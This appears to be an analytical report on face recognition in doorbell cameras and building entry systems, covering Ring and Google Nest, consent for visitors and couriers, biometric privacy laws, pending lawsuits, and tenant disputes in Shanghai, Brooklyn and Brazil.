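An internal email from October 2025 added to the suspicion. In it, Siminoff told employees that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that he could see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods", according to TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhods'*. Android Authority reported Ring's reply that he was describing the long-term potential of features that customers control, and that the company had no plan to track people.

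The email doesn't mention face recognition, but Siminoff wrote of ending crime, so he evidently had uses beyond finding dogs in mind. He also told Pogue that he had considered a version for missing children and people with dementia, though Ring was "not at all actively working on it". Such a search could save someone's life, but it would need the kind of software critics feared, which can look for a particular person across many homes.

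### Whether people changed their behaviour

No one appears to have published figures showing that Ring's sales fell or that customers cancelled their subscriptions in unusual numbers. Futurism reported that furious customers were disconnecting and even destroying their cameras, but gave no count. Videos of people smashing doorbells can attract a lot of attention even if very few customers do it.

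A representative survey suggests that most viewers liked the advertisement. HarrisX (2026) showed 9,707 US adults up to five Super Bowl commercials each, and more than 500 people rated each commercial. Ring's ranked second out of 70 on a score that combined eight measures, including appeal, believability and effect on the company's reputation.

Online comments turned against Ring within days. The media monitoring firm PeakMetrics found that 35.2% of early mentions connected with the Super Bowl were positive and 24.4% negative, but *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* describes an intense privacy backlash within 72 hours. This is consistent with the HarrisX result because HarrisX surveyed a cross-section of adults, a much more typical group than people who post about a doorbell company. HarrisX had also just shown them the commercial, and it published the results on the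 day Ring dropped Flock, so many of them may not have heard the criticism.

Organisations made the clearest changes. Ring ended its partnership with Flock, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that some cities had done the same. Flock was already being criticised over immigration enforcement, so the advertisement may have been only part of the reason. It is also unclear whether the backlash led Ring to introduce TAKE, which must have taken a long time to design.

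Despite the controversy, Ring launched its neighbourhood network in the UK in October 2026. The launch led Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, to ask whether community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

Ring could measure the effect on customers quite easily, because it must know how many switched off Search Party or Familiar Faces, or moved to end-to-end encryption, in the weeks before and after the game. These numbers would be more informative than sales, because an owner who has already paid for a doorbell may keep it and change the settings.

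### Opinion on government access

YouGov surveyed 1,003 US adult citizens for *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) on 15–18 June, four months after the advertisement. Asked about the US government monitoring data from a citizen's smart-home devices, 5% said it was always acceptable, 51% said it was acceptable only when the person is under investigation for a crime, 31% said it was never acceptable and 12% were not sure. The margin of error was four percentage points.

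30% of people put their online photos and files off limits, and a similar share did so for smart-home data. Only medical records got clearly more "never" answers (45%). For face recognition in public places, 26% answered "never".

The 51% broadly agree with the principle behind Ring's warrant rule, although being under investigation is a looser condition than having a judge approve a search. In the same survey, 79% supported requiring online platforms to tell users when government agencies ask for their data. Ring normally tells the account owner about these requests, but it has no rule for telling visitors who appear in the video.

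Opinion on police face recognition was more divided, with 43% in favour of a ban, 35% against and 22% unsure. Pew's 2019 results looked more favourable to police use, but Pew asked about one particular purpose, not a complete ban, so the difference doesn't show that opinion has changed.

YouGov's results can't show an effect of the Super Bowl advertisement either, because the report gives no comparable figures from before it aired. The question also asked about smart-home data, which covers thermostats and light bulbs as well as doorbells, and did not mention faces.

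More importantly, YouGov asked about monitoring people through their own devices, whereas a doorbell mostly records other people. If police get a warrant for video of a burglary suspect, they may also obtain images of the face of a courier whom nobody is investigating. Someone among the 51% could reasonably accept the search of the suspect but object to police keeping the courier's face, and the survey did not record that distinction.

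## Consent from people who did not choose the camera

An owner can switch on face recognition in a minute or two, but the law may require consent from people the owner cannot ask beforehand. According to SmarterArticles, Google warns camera owners on its help page that they "might need to get consent" from people who visit their home. An owner can ask a sister or a regular babysitter in advance, but by the time the owner could ask an unfamiliar courier, the camera has already made a template of the courier's face.

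### What a courier can find out and delete

In October 2025, Senator Markey asked Amazon how it would get informed consent from everyone Ring's cameras scan, including delivery workers. Amazon replied that customers agree to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent. When he asked how people approaching a door would learn about the scan, Amazon referred him to the same answer, which describes a message to the owner but no notice that a courier would see.

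A courier therefore depends on the owner to put up a sign or say something. Ring asks owners to notify "the people you choose to save", which leaves out a courier whose face stays in the library without a name.

EFF asked Ring whether it would seek consent from anyone except owners and, if not, how it would legally justify processing other people's face data. Ring again answered that it expects customers to obey the law. An owner who needs every visitor's consent in advance can do that only by leaving facial recognition off. Ring's answer is therefore harder to defend than a carmaker's expectation that drivers will obey speed limits, since drivers can obey them and still use the car.

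Amazon's letter gives couriers no way to find out whether Ring holds their template. Amazon leaves deletion to owners, saying they are "best positioned to identify and manage specific videos". That is reasonable for a guest who wants one friend to delete one clip, but close to useless for a courier. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) named delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, as the people whose privacy the feature threatens most.

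Suppose a driver delivers to 5,000 different homes in a year and one in 50 has facial recognition switched on. About 100 owners might then hold a template of the driver's face. Because the driver can't tell which owners have one, the driver would have to ask all 5,000 to delete it, and the next delivery to any of the 100 would create a new template.

Ring could offer a single deletion request for all its cameras, but to find a delivery driver's templates, it would have to scan the driver's face again and search every customer's library for it. Ring told EFF it could not perform that search for the police. A permanent opt-out list would be no better, since Ring would have to store the driver's face and check every visitor against it. Deleting unmatched faces immediately would help couriers more, because there would usually be no template left to delete.

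Ring has also given different answers about how long it keeps a stranger's face. It told EFF that it removes an unnamed profile if the person isn't seen again within the customer's video storage period, which can be 30 to 180 days. Less than three weeks later, Amazon told Markey that the period was 30 days, which is also the figure on the help page. Amazon also told him that Ring keeps named faces until the customer deletes them, without mentioning the 180-day limit now on the help page.

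In his February 2026 reply, Markey complained that members of the public had "no right to consent to a facial scan". Amazon has kept the facial recognition feature, which a senator can't order it to drop.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has the strictest American law on face data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which covers any "scan" of face geometry. Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. The company must also publish a deletion schedule. The release can be signed electronically, but a courier would have to sign it before coming within about two metres of the doorbell.

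Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any further harm. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, so a courier scanned once a week could, in theory, have claimed $52,000 a year. In 2024 the legislature changed the law so that a company's repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation.

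A company with many cameras could still owe very large sums. If a million people in Illinois each had a claim for $1,000, the total would be $1 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about software that recognised faces in photographs and suggested names for them. A doorbell with facial recognition does roughly the same with video.

BIPA applies to individuals as well as companies, so an owner could in principle face a claim. It is unclear how a court would divide responsibility between an owner who switched recognition on and a company that ran it.

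BIPA may also leave some strangers unprotected. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but appeared in his friends' photographs. Facebook had computed a temporary "face signature" from his picture to check whether he matched any of its users. The court held that the signature could not identify him, so BIPA did not cover it. The ruling might help the maker of a camera that discards a courier's template as soon as it fails to match. Ring would find the ruling harder to rely on, because it keeps an unnamed template to recognise the same person again.

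### Texas, Portland and Quebec

Ring also withholds Familiar Faces in Texas, Quebec, and Portland, Oregon. The rules in these places differ a good deal.

| Place | Main rule | Who can enforce it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and a written release before collection | Any affected person | $1,000 or $5,000 per person, or actual losses |
| Texas | Notice and consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
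| Portland | No face recognition by private entities in places of public accommodation | Anyone the violation injures | $1,000 per day, or actual losses |
| Quebec | Express consent, and disclosure to the privacy regulator, before using biometrics to confirm identity | Mainly the regulator | Orders to stop or to destroy the data, and fines |

Texas doesn't require written consent, and a courier there can't sue under the state's biometric law. But the attorney general can seek far more per violation than anyone can in Illinois, and has pursued large companies. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. In 2025, Google settled several privacy claims with the state for $1.375 billion, including one over face data from products such as the Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera.

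Portland's ban seems not to cover homes, because it applies to shops, hotels and other places open to the public, and its definition of them excludes private residences. Ring's reason for staying out may be that customers also put its cameras outside small businesses, and it would be hard to tell a café's doorbell from a flat's. Quebec requires a company to tell the regulator about a biometric database at least 60 days before using it, and to get each person's express consent.

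Google withholds its version only in Illinois, which it describes as a precaution. It offers the feature in Texas, where Ring does not, although the two companies' features are very similar. Google may be relying on the words "commercial purpose" in the Texas law, since a householder who wants to know who is at the door doesn't have one. Ring may think that selling the feature by subscription counts as a commercial purpose.

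The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Ring's Face Scan Plan* argues that many state laws require companies to get a person's affirmative consent before running face recognition on them. Virginia's law, for example, requires consent to process biometric data that identifies someone, but its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from a photograph or video. The law also protects people only when they act in an individual or household context, so it doesn't cover a courier at work.

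### Household cameras in Europe and the UK

Ring's help page lists the feature as available only in the United States and Canada. However, Sigwalt (2026) alleges in *Class Action Complaint* that Ring launched it in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing a TechRadar article from that month. A help page written for North American customers could easily omit a British launch. The article is some evidence of the launch, but it doesn't establish that British customers can use the feature now.

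If they can, European-style data protection law applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in almost the same form after leaving the EU, exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who films their own children in their own garden does not have to give anyone a privacy notice.

The household exemption is narrower for cameras that record beyond the property. František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family had suffered several attacks, put a camera on his house that recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. After someone broke a window, the police used his recording to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity.

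Ryneš's camera could still be legal. The court pointed out that the law lets people process data for legitimate interests, such as protecting their property and family. An owner whose camera films the pavement has to weigh those interests against other people's privacy, tell people about the camera, and respond to requests for copies or deletion. A British courier filmed on the pavement therefore has rights against the owner that an American courier usually lacks. If the camera films only the owner's front path, the exemption may apply, and the courier may not have those rights.

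An English judge weighed a homeowner's security against his neighbour's privacy in *Fairhurst v Woodard* in 2021. Jon Woodard had put up several cameras, including a Ring doorbell, after thieves tried to take his car. His neighbour Mary Fairhurst sued him for harassment and for breaking data protection law, and won both claims. But the judge accepted the doorbell's video, because it would record Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, and Woodard had good reason to protect his home. The judge objected more strongly to the sound, since his devices could pick up conversations well beyond his property. A county court decided the case, so other judges don't have to follow it.

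The doorbell in that case had no face recognition. If it had, Woodard's position would have been much weaker. Under GDPR, a face template used to identify someone is special category data, like health records and religious beliefs, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing it. The owner needs one of a short list of exceptions. For a home camera, the obvious one is explicit consent, which people must give freely. A courier who would lose a day's pay by refusing can hardly do that.

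The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considered a very similar case in its guidelines on video devices. A hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when important guests arrive, and those guests have all agreed to it. The board concluded that the system would still be unlawful unless every other guest it scans has also agreed. If Chris consents to an alert at a friend's door, the same reasoning still requires the courier's consent.

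GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover the camera company. According to its preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for household purposes.

### The lawsuits against Amazon and Google

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. He alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature collected his face data without his consent when he visited friends and relatives, and that Ring still has his face template. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature had collected, with a separate group for Virginia.

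His original complaint makes six kinds of claim: unfair business practices, commercial use of his likeness, breach of Virginia's computer crime law, intrusion on his private affairs, negligence and unjust enrichment. It values one person's face data at $20 to $134, less than a seventh of the $1,000 minimum in Illinois.

Some of these claims look weak under Virginia law. Sigwalt relies partly on the state's data protection act, which only the attorney general can enforce. Virginia's courts have also generally refused to allow lawsuits for intrusion on private affairs. This probably explains why later complaints turn to California law. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) lists a California consumer protection claim against Amazon that was not among Sigwalt's original six. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now calls the case *Ortega v. Amazon.com* and records an amended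 complaint, so the claims and the plaintiffs may both have changed.

Two allegations in the original complaint are weak. Sigwalt doubts that Ring deletes recognised faces after 180 days, because customers who resubscribe can resume using their saved profiles. But Ring counts the 180 days from the last recognition, so a customer who resubscribes after three months would still find the profiles there. He also cites survey figures, such as 77% of people being uncomfortable with face recognition in public places, as evidence of American ideas about privacy, but they come from an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of people in Britain.

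Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broad state laws can't be used to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, 22 September).

The first argument is hard to answer because people can't easily prove a scan that nobody told them about. It is still a fair objection to Sigwalt's original complaint, which names no house, camera or date. He could probably find better evidence than a courier could, because his friends and relatives can check their Ring apps to see whether recognition was on and search for recordings labelled with his name. Proof is much harder for people who only walk past, and many who pass a Ring doorbell on the pavement were probably never within its short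 range.

The second argument may be more dangerous for the plaintiffs. If a state decided not to let individuals sue over biometric data, a judge may be reluctant to let them do so under a general consumer law.

The cases against Google began four weeks after Sigwalt's. In *Fennessy v. Google*, eight Virginia residents allege that Nest cameras scan everyone in view and compare each face with a stored library. According to SmarterArticles, they say they have never bought a Nest product or agreed to Google's terms. Barbara Trevino of Glendale, California, sued two days later. She relies on California's law against intrusion and its constitutional right to privacy, which Californians can enforce against companies as well as the government. These give her a stronger legal basis than the Virginia residents have under their state's law, if she can show that a camera scanned her.

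On 4 September, Judge Edward Davila combined *Fennessy*, *Trevino* and a later case, *Miller v. Google*, as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a joint complaint, and Google had until 1 December to respond. Levine's *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (2026) noted in October that there was no settlement and nothing to claim. Baird Holm also describes *Morgan v. Google*, which has the same filing date as a suit reported in Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* (2026). SmarterArticles does not list *Morgan* among the combined cases, and it is unclear what became of it.

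As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether either company broke the law or to have allowed either case to proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs' accounts of how the companies treated them remain allegations.

### Whether the owner or the company does the scanning

Both companies tell owners to comply with consent laws, which makes sense only if the owner is doing the scanning. Owners do make some important decisions, such as switching recognition on, aiming the camera and choosing whom to name. But Ring wrote the software, runs it on its own servers, stores the templates there and decides when to delete them. An owner could not, for example, set a stranger's template to be deleted after an hour.

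The argument is stronger for cameras that process faces locally. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a BIPA claim about unlocking phones by face or fingerprint because the data stayed on the users' own devices and under their control. Google could make the same argument for its newer Nest cameras, but its older models and Ring's cameras do not keep face data on the device. *Barnett* also differs because the users scanned their own faces or fingerprints, while a courier is scanned by someone else's camera.

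Companies might regret fully winning the argument that the owner does the scanning, because the owner would then also be the person to sue. A doorbell that exposes its buyer to a claim from every courier would be hard to sell.

### How much privacy a visitor has at the door

Someone who walks up to a front door expects the people inside to see them, and in most places the owner is allowed to film them too. American privacy law has traditionally done little to protect what anyone can see from a public place. A household that uses facial recognition learns only who came to its own door, which it could have learned by looking out of the window.

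This is a good answer to someone who objects to being filmed, but a weaker one to someone who objects to a stored face template, because looking out of a window doesn't create one. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that making a face template without consent "invades an individual's private affairs". Its decisions bind the courts hearing the Amazon and Google cases, but *Patel* concerned people in Illinois, whose legislature had given them a specific right. The judges will have to decide how much of the ruling applies to people from states with no such right.

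### What withholding the feature proves

Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces everywhere, and both sides can use this as evidence. Sigwalt argues that Ring can evidently follow biometric privacy laws but chooses not to elsewhere. EFF considers the feature's absence from Illinois and Texas a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there.

Sigwalt's argument proves less than it seems to. Ring has shown that it can switch a feature off by location, which is easy, but not that it can obtain a courier's consent. The withdrawal suggests that it can't easily get that consent, because Ring would presumably like to sell the feature in Illinois and Texas, which together have more than 40 million people.

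EFF's inference is more persuasive for Illinois, where Google made the same decision, than for Texas, where it did not. Portland is the clearest reason not to read too much into a withdrawal, since the ban there doesn't seem to apply to homes. A company may leave a small market simply because a lawsuit would cost more than its sales there bring in.

Getting consent from regular visitors is quite feasible. An owner could send a visitor a link, and the visitor could read the terms, agree and supply a photo before the next visit. Ring could require this for every named profile without losing the main benefit of its facial recognition feature. The camera would still have to scan a courier to check whether they have a profile, so lawmakers would need to decide whether to allow a scan without consent if the system deletes the result immediately.

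## Face recognition at the entrances of shared buildings

Tenants who dislike the face scanner at their building's entrance cannot avoid it as easily as they could avoid a friend's doorbell. In a block of flats or a gated compound, a landlord, management company or residents' committee usually chooses the entry system. Residents may have to enrol in it and use it several times a day, although they have no more control over it than a courier has over a customer's doorbell.

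### From enrolment to refusal

At least three housing complexes on Xietu Road in central Shanghai began installing face entry in November 2019. According to Sixth Tone's *How the Cameras Reached China's Front Doors* (2020), each compound's residential committee required residents to provide their national ID and phone numbers and have their faces scanned. Terminus, a private contractor, then added them to a list of people allowed in. To enter, residents look into a scanner on the front door and wait a few seconds for the door to unlock.

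A shared entrance has far more people enrolled than a home lock does, so it needs a much stricter match threshold. With 1,500 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, the door would open to about one in seven strangers.

Unlike a metal key, a face recognition system can also record who came in, through which door and when. A management company could tell from a few months of these records when a tenant works nights or goes away.

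Guests are harder to deal with. A building can enrol regular visitors, such as carers, but most others have to ring a flat or ask a guard. The scanner may compare a guest's face with every enrolled face before leaving the door locked. The system at Tianlin No. 12 Village, another Shanghai complex, automatically alerts the police if it detects non-residents lingering. A guest waiting downstairs for a friend could presumably trigger an alert.

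The consequences of refusing depend on whether the building offers another way in. Some residents on Xietu Road refused to have their faces scanned and used a new electronic card instead. Du, a 22-year-old student who was not on the list, found that his old card had stopped working and climbed onto a second-floor balcony to get into his flat.

### What surveys found

Americans were almost evenly divided in 2019 on whether landlords should use face recognition to track who enters or leaves their buildings. In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 US adults that June, 36% found this acceptable and 34% found it unacceptable, a gap small enough to be chance. Another 15% were unsure, and 13% had never heard of face recognition. Slightly fewer respondents (30%) accepted employers using it to record attendance, and 41% found that unacceptable. Far more accepted police using it to look for threats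 in public spaces.

Pew's wording may have lowered the figure for landlords. The same system can track residents and open the door for them, but tracking sounds worse. The sample also included homeowners, so the 36% does not measure what tenants think.

In China, the think tank of Beijing News, a state media outlet, surveyed 1,515 people in 2021. Borak's *Facial recognition is used in China for everything from refuse collection* reports that 68.64% opposed using face recognition for access to residential areas. Opposition was higher for commercial zones (87.46%) and lower for places such as hospitals, schools and offices (43% to 52%). The decimals overstate the survey's precision, since even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

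An earlier Chinese survey seems more favourable. In 2019, a think tank affiliated with the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily questioned 6,152 people. Most considered face recognition more convenient in each of five settings, including public rental housing. But according to Sixth Tone, 80% were concerned that an operator might leak their information, and over 40% did not know how their face data was stored.

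The two Chinese results are compatible, because someone can find face entry quicker than a card and still want the compound to stop using it. Opposition may also have grown between 2019 and 2021, when privacy disputes were in the news, but the surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish that.

No one appears to have published a newer representative survey on landlords or compounds in either country, or to have surveyed a random sample of residents who live with face entry. Evidence about these residents' daily experience therefore comes mostly from reporters' interviews.

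### Shanghai's compounds and Hangzhou's draft rule

Shanghai had around 2,700 "smart communities" in February 2019 and more than 9,000 by January 2020. The city's public security bureau wanted a third of the residential complexes in each urban district to qualify by the end of 2020. Fewer had face recognition at their entrances, because a complex could qualify with other technology, such as sensors that detect rubbish thrown from windows.

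Most of the Xietu Road residents in Sixth Tone's report liked the scanners. Chen Chong, a 51-year-old seafood salesman, and a 72-year-old named Li found the system more convenient and were pleased that it had cost them nothing. Chen laughed off a question about privacy, saying "Every housing complex is doing this". But he was describing how common the scanners are, and people often put up with common practices they would not have chosen.

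Other residents were angry that their committees had not consulted them properly, and one called the city's public hotline to demand answers. In 2018, a man in the Songjiang district had complained to the mayor about face recognition cameras installed in his complex without residents' consent. Several neighbourhoods refused to install face recognition, according to Xue Zelin, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. A committee's refusal protects all residents, including those who would have been afraid to object alone.

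The best-known individual objector was Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who opposed face entry at residential complexes in March 2020. She argued in TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020) that data security problems appear where security is weakest. This is a good argument against collecting face data at thousands of compounds, since few of them can protect it as well as a bank can.

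Hangzhou, a large city near Shanghai, then considered draft rules in October 2020 that would have stopped property managers from demanding face or fingerprint scans from residents entering their compounds. Caixin Global's *East China Internet Hub Mulls Ban on Facial Recognition in Residential Areas* (2020) reported that Hangzhou would be the first city in China to write such a ban into local law if it approved the draft. Compounds could still have offered face entry to residents who wanted it, although the rule is often called a ban on face recognition.

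Sixth Tone reported that Shanghai later drafted its own rules, under which operators would need users' consent and should collect as little data as possible. Consent means little if residents have no other practical way into their building, a problem the Hangzhou draft addressed more directly.

### Atlantic Plaza Towers

Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, New York, stopped their landlord from installing a face recognition entry system. The complex has 718 rent-stabilised flats in two buildings in the Brownsville neighbourhood. Residents already used a key fob to pass through three doors, NBC New York reported. In July 2018, the landlord, Robert Nelson, applied to replace the fobs with face recognition.

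A landlord in Brownsville, Brooklyn, needed the state housing agency's permission to install face recognition because the flats were rent-regulated. The agency had never handled such an application before, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019). Tenants in most American buildings have no comparable chance to object before scanners are installed.

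On 1 May 2019, lawyers filed objections on behalf of 134 residents. Their attorney, Samar Katnani, told CityLab (2019) that the landlord had made clear that nobody could opt out. The residents disputed Nelson's argument that their biometric data was the same as a photograph, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019). They also objected to giving him control over the data.

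Many of the tenants were women of colour, and Icemae Downes, who had lived there for more than 50 years, told the Brooklyn Eagle that such systems don't scan their faces accurately. NIST's tests partly support her, but the large differences between groups were in false matches. At a front door, a false match would let in a stranger who resembles a resident, not lock a resident out.

Downes also believed that the landlord wanted the system for future tenants, because the area was gentrifying. More accurate software would not address this objection. Tranae' Moran, one of the organisers, argued more broadly in a piece for the AI Now Institute that tenants were defending a right to live at home without algorithms watching their every move. Moran also mentioned the risk of cyberattacks.

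Nelson dropped the plan later in 2019. Gothamist's *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan* quotes another tenant, Fabian Rogers, who called this a "great half step" because he wanted a law that would cover other buildings too.

The 134 objectors are fewer than one for every five flats. The other residents didn't necessarily approve, since some may not have known about the filing or may have feared trouble with their landlord. But the case doesn't establish that most of them were opposed either.

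New York landlords have continued to install face entry elsewhere. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes a redesigned 42-storey tower in Manhattan that invited prospective tenants to enter "effortlessly with facial recognition technology". Guerrero also found 182 flats rented since 2021 whose listings on the property site StreetEasy promoted face entry as a security feature. Nobody knows how many buildings have it, because owners don't have to register it with the city.

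Those advertisements are modest evidence that some renters like the idea, or at least that landlords think they do. A person who picks the Manhattan tower knows about the scanner before signing the lease, whereas Downes had lived at Atlantic Plaza for half a century when her landlord proposed one.

### Condominiums in Brazil

In Brazil, some condominium residents have objected to compulsory facial recognition at the entrances of buildings where they may own their flats. Idec, a consumer association, wrote a legal opinion that its members can use when facial recognition is compulsory in their building. Idec argues that requiring a face scan to enter one's own home is an abusive practice under consumer law if there are other ways to identify residents.

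Idec interprets Brazil's data protection law to mean that a condominium should get free and informed consent from each resident. If this is right, a majority vote at a residents' meeting is not enough, because neighbours can't consent on someone else's behalf. Condominiums often rely instead on an exception for preventing fraud. Idec acknowledges this exception but considers it a poor fit, because it does not apply when residents' fundamental rights outweigh the building's interest.

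The association also doubts that face entry makes a building safer, since a criminal can force a resident to open the door with their face just as easily as with a key. Idec weighs this uncertain benefit against the risk of leaks and of higher error rates for Black women. Leaks are a realistic concern. In 2024, police in São Paulo state began investigating an attack on a face recognition system that had exposed data about condominium residents.

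So far, the change has mostly been in the advice given to buildings. Correio Braziliense (2024) advised condominiums to have a qualified professional write a data protection impact report, and to explain the risks to residents before asking for consent. The national data protection authority (ANPD) held a consultation on biometric data from June to August 2025, with 18 questions on subjects including face recognition and the legal grounds for using it. ANPD's *Nota Técnica nº 23/2025* (2025) describes the consultation as a way of gathering material for future regulation, so it did not itself give residents another way to enter their buildings.

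### The case for face entry

Face entry solves the problem of lost and copied keys. Nelson wanted to replace the fobs at Atlantic Plaza because lost ones could end up in the wrong hands and people could now copy them fairly easily, according to Pulse Uganda's *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*. A manager can cancel a fob that a tenant reports lost, but may never learn about a copy. With face entry, residents don't have a fob that they could lose or lend to someone.

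This also makes unauthorised subletting harder. Neighbours may welcome that if a flat has new strangers in it every weekend, and so may a public landlord with a waiting list. But the same rule also excludes people like Du, who could not enrol because he was subletting without an official contract. He told Sixth Tone that he would gladly have registered his face.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Shanghai's authorities claim that crime has all but disappeared in most smart communities, but these often installed several technologies together. Attributing the drop to face entry would require a comparison with similar compounds that don't have it. Making people feel safer is a separate benefit. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Can video surveillance systems promote the perception of safety?*, surveyed 1,080 Beijing residents and found that women felt safer and more comfortable with video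 surveillance, and that people who knew more about the systems also felt safer. However, the study was about surveillance cameras, which, unlike face entry systems, don't control who gets into a building.

Face entry could be particularly useful to older and disabled residents. Li, the 72-year-old in Shanghai, no longer has to remember his keycard. Someone who walks with crutches or has painful hands could get in without searching a bag. It might be harder for others, such as a wheelchair user whose face is below the scanner's view or a blind resident who can't tell where to look. A building with both a scanner and keycards would serve all of them better than one with only a scanner.

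A property app can provide some of the convenience of face entry without scanning faces. *Resident Expectations Is Helping Drive Multifamily Access Control Investment* (Bosch, 2026) cites a 2026 Parks Associates report in which nearly half of American apartment renters valued being able to unlock their front door through such an app. Face entry still has some advantage for residents whose hands are full or whose phone battery is flat.

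### Whether the law guarantees another way in

China has had a national rule against compulsory face scans since 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, prohibit using face recognition as the only way to verify identity if another method would work. Anyone who refuses must get a "reasonable, convenient, and fast" alternative. The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) lists the entrances of residential areas among the places where compulsory scans had caused wide concern.

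Because the alternative to face recognition must be convenient, a compound cannot comply by offering a card that residents have to collect each morning from a distant office. The measures also forbid coercing people into face verification on the grounds of improving service, and let people withdraw consent. Face data must stay inside the recognition device unless the person separately agrees to send it elsewhere or another law allows it.

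The guarantee has two possible gaps. Other national regulations can override it. It also might not cover a door that compares a face with everyone on a list, if the measures are read literally. They define "identity verification" as comparing a face with one stored record to confirm that both belong to the same person, and they treat comparison with a whole list as identifying a specific individual. Officials evidently intended the guarantee to cover such doors, given the concern about residential entrances, but a property manager could argue that it doesn't.

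New York City's tenant data law has more detailed rules about data but weaker rules about the entrance itself. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 63* (2021) covers apartment buildings with electronic entry systems of any kind, from key cards to face scanners. An owner needs a tenant's express consent before collecting face data, and a parent's written permission for a child's. Guests must consent too. The owner must normally destroy entry records within 90 days, and remove a tenant's face data within 90 days after the tenant moves out or withdraws consent.

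The law also bars owners from using the records to harass or evict a tenant, so a landlord who spots an unauthorised subletter in the logs can't use those logs to evict. But owners may give data to the police for an active investigation, even without a warrant. This is relevant to the fear Guerrero reports among immigrants' advocates that face data could reach immigration authorities.

The law bars owners from requiring tenants to use the electronic system to enter their own flats, but it has no such rule for the building's front door. A tenant could therefore have an ordinary key to the flat and still need a face scan to reach it. The consent rule should help, because tenants who may refuse to give face data must have another way to get home, but the law does not state this explicitly. The law gives tenants a specific right to sue only if the owner unlawfully sells their data, and they can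 choose damages of $200 to $1,000 per sale instead of proving a loss.

A city bill would go further and prohibit apartment owners from using biometric recognition to identify tenants or their guests. Its sponsor, Pierina Ana Sanchez, introduced it in January 2026 as *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026). It is the third attempt, after *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2023) lapsed with 21 sponsors and *NYC Council Introduction 425* (2024) lapsed with 27, a majority of the council's 51 members. A total ban would protect people who can't safely refuse, but it would also take the option away from residents who want it.

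A narrower proposal, the New York State Senate's *S. 10635*, would require any door with an electronic entry system to have either backup power or another way in during a failure. An owner could comply by fitting a battery to a face scanner. An earlier Senate bill would have given residents a real alternative by requiring a fob, card, digital key or passcode alongside any app.

| Rule | Status | Does it guarantee another way in? |
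|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou's draft property rules | Draft in October 2020 | In effect, by forbidding managers to demand a face or fingerprint scan |
| China's national measures | In force since June 2025 | Yes, and it must be convenient, but other national rules can override this |
| New York City's tenant data law | Passed in 2021 | Yes for the flat; not expressly for the building's front door |
| New York City's Introduction 428 | Introduced in January 2026 | In effect, by prohibiting biometric recognition of tenants and guests |
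| New York State's S. 10635 | Proposed | Only during a failure, and backup power would be enough |
| Brazil's consumer and data protection laws | In force | Yes, according to Idec |

### Why high use is not acceptance

A management company may point out that nearly everyone uses the scanner. To see what this is worth, let A be the share of residents who would choose face entry if a card worked just as well. Let c be the share of the others who use their face anyway, because the card is a nuisance or doesn't exist. The share who use face entry is then

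U = A + (1 − A) × c

Suppose that 95% of residents use the face scanner. If the card is nearly as good, perhaps only half of the unwilling residents give in and use the scanner. Then c, the share of unwilling residents who give in, is 0.5 and A, the share of all residents who are willing, is 90%, so the system is popular. If residents have to pay a deposit for the card and renew it in person every month, perhaps nine in ten unwilling residents give in. Then c is 0.9 and A is only 50%. If there is no card, c is 1 and everyone uses the scanner, whatever they think of it. The company's records contain U, the share of residents who use the scanner, but not A or c.

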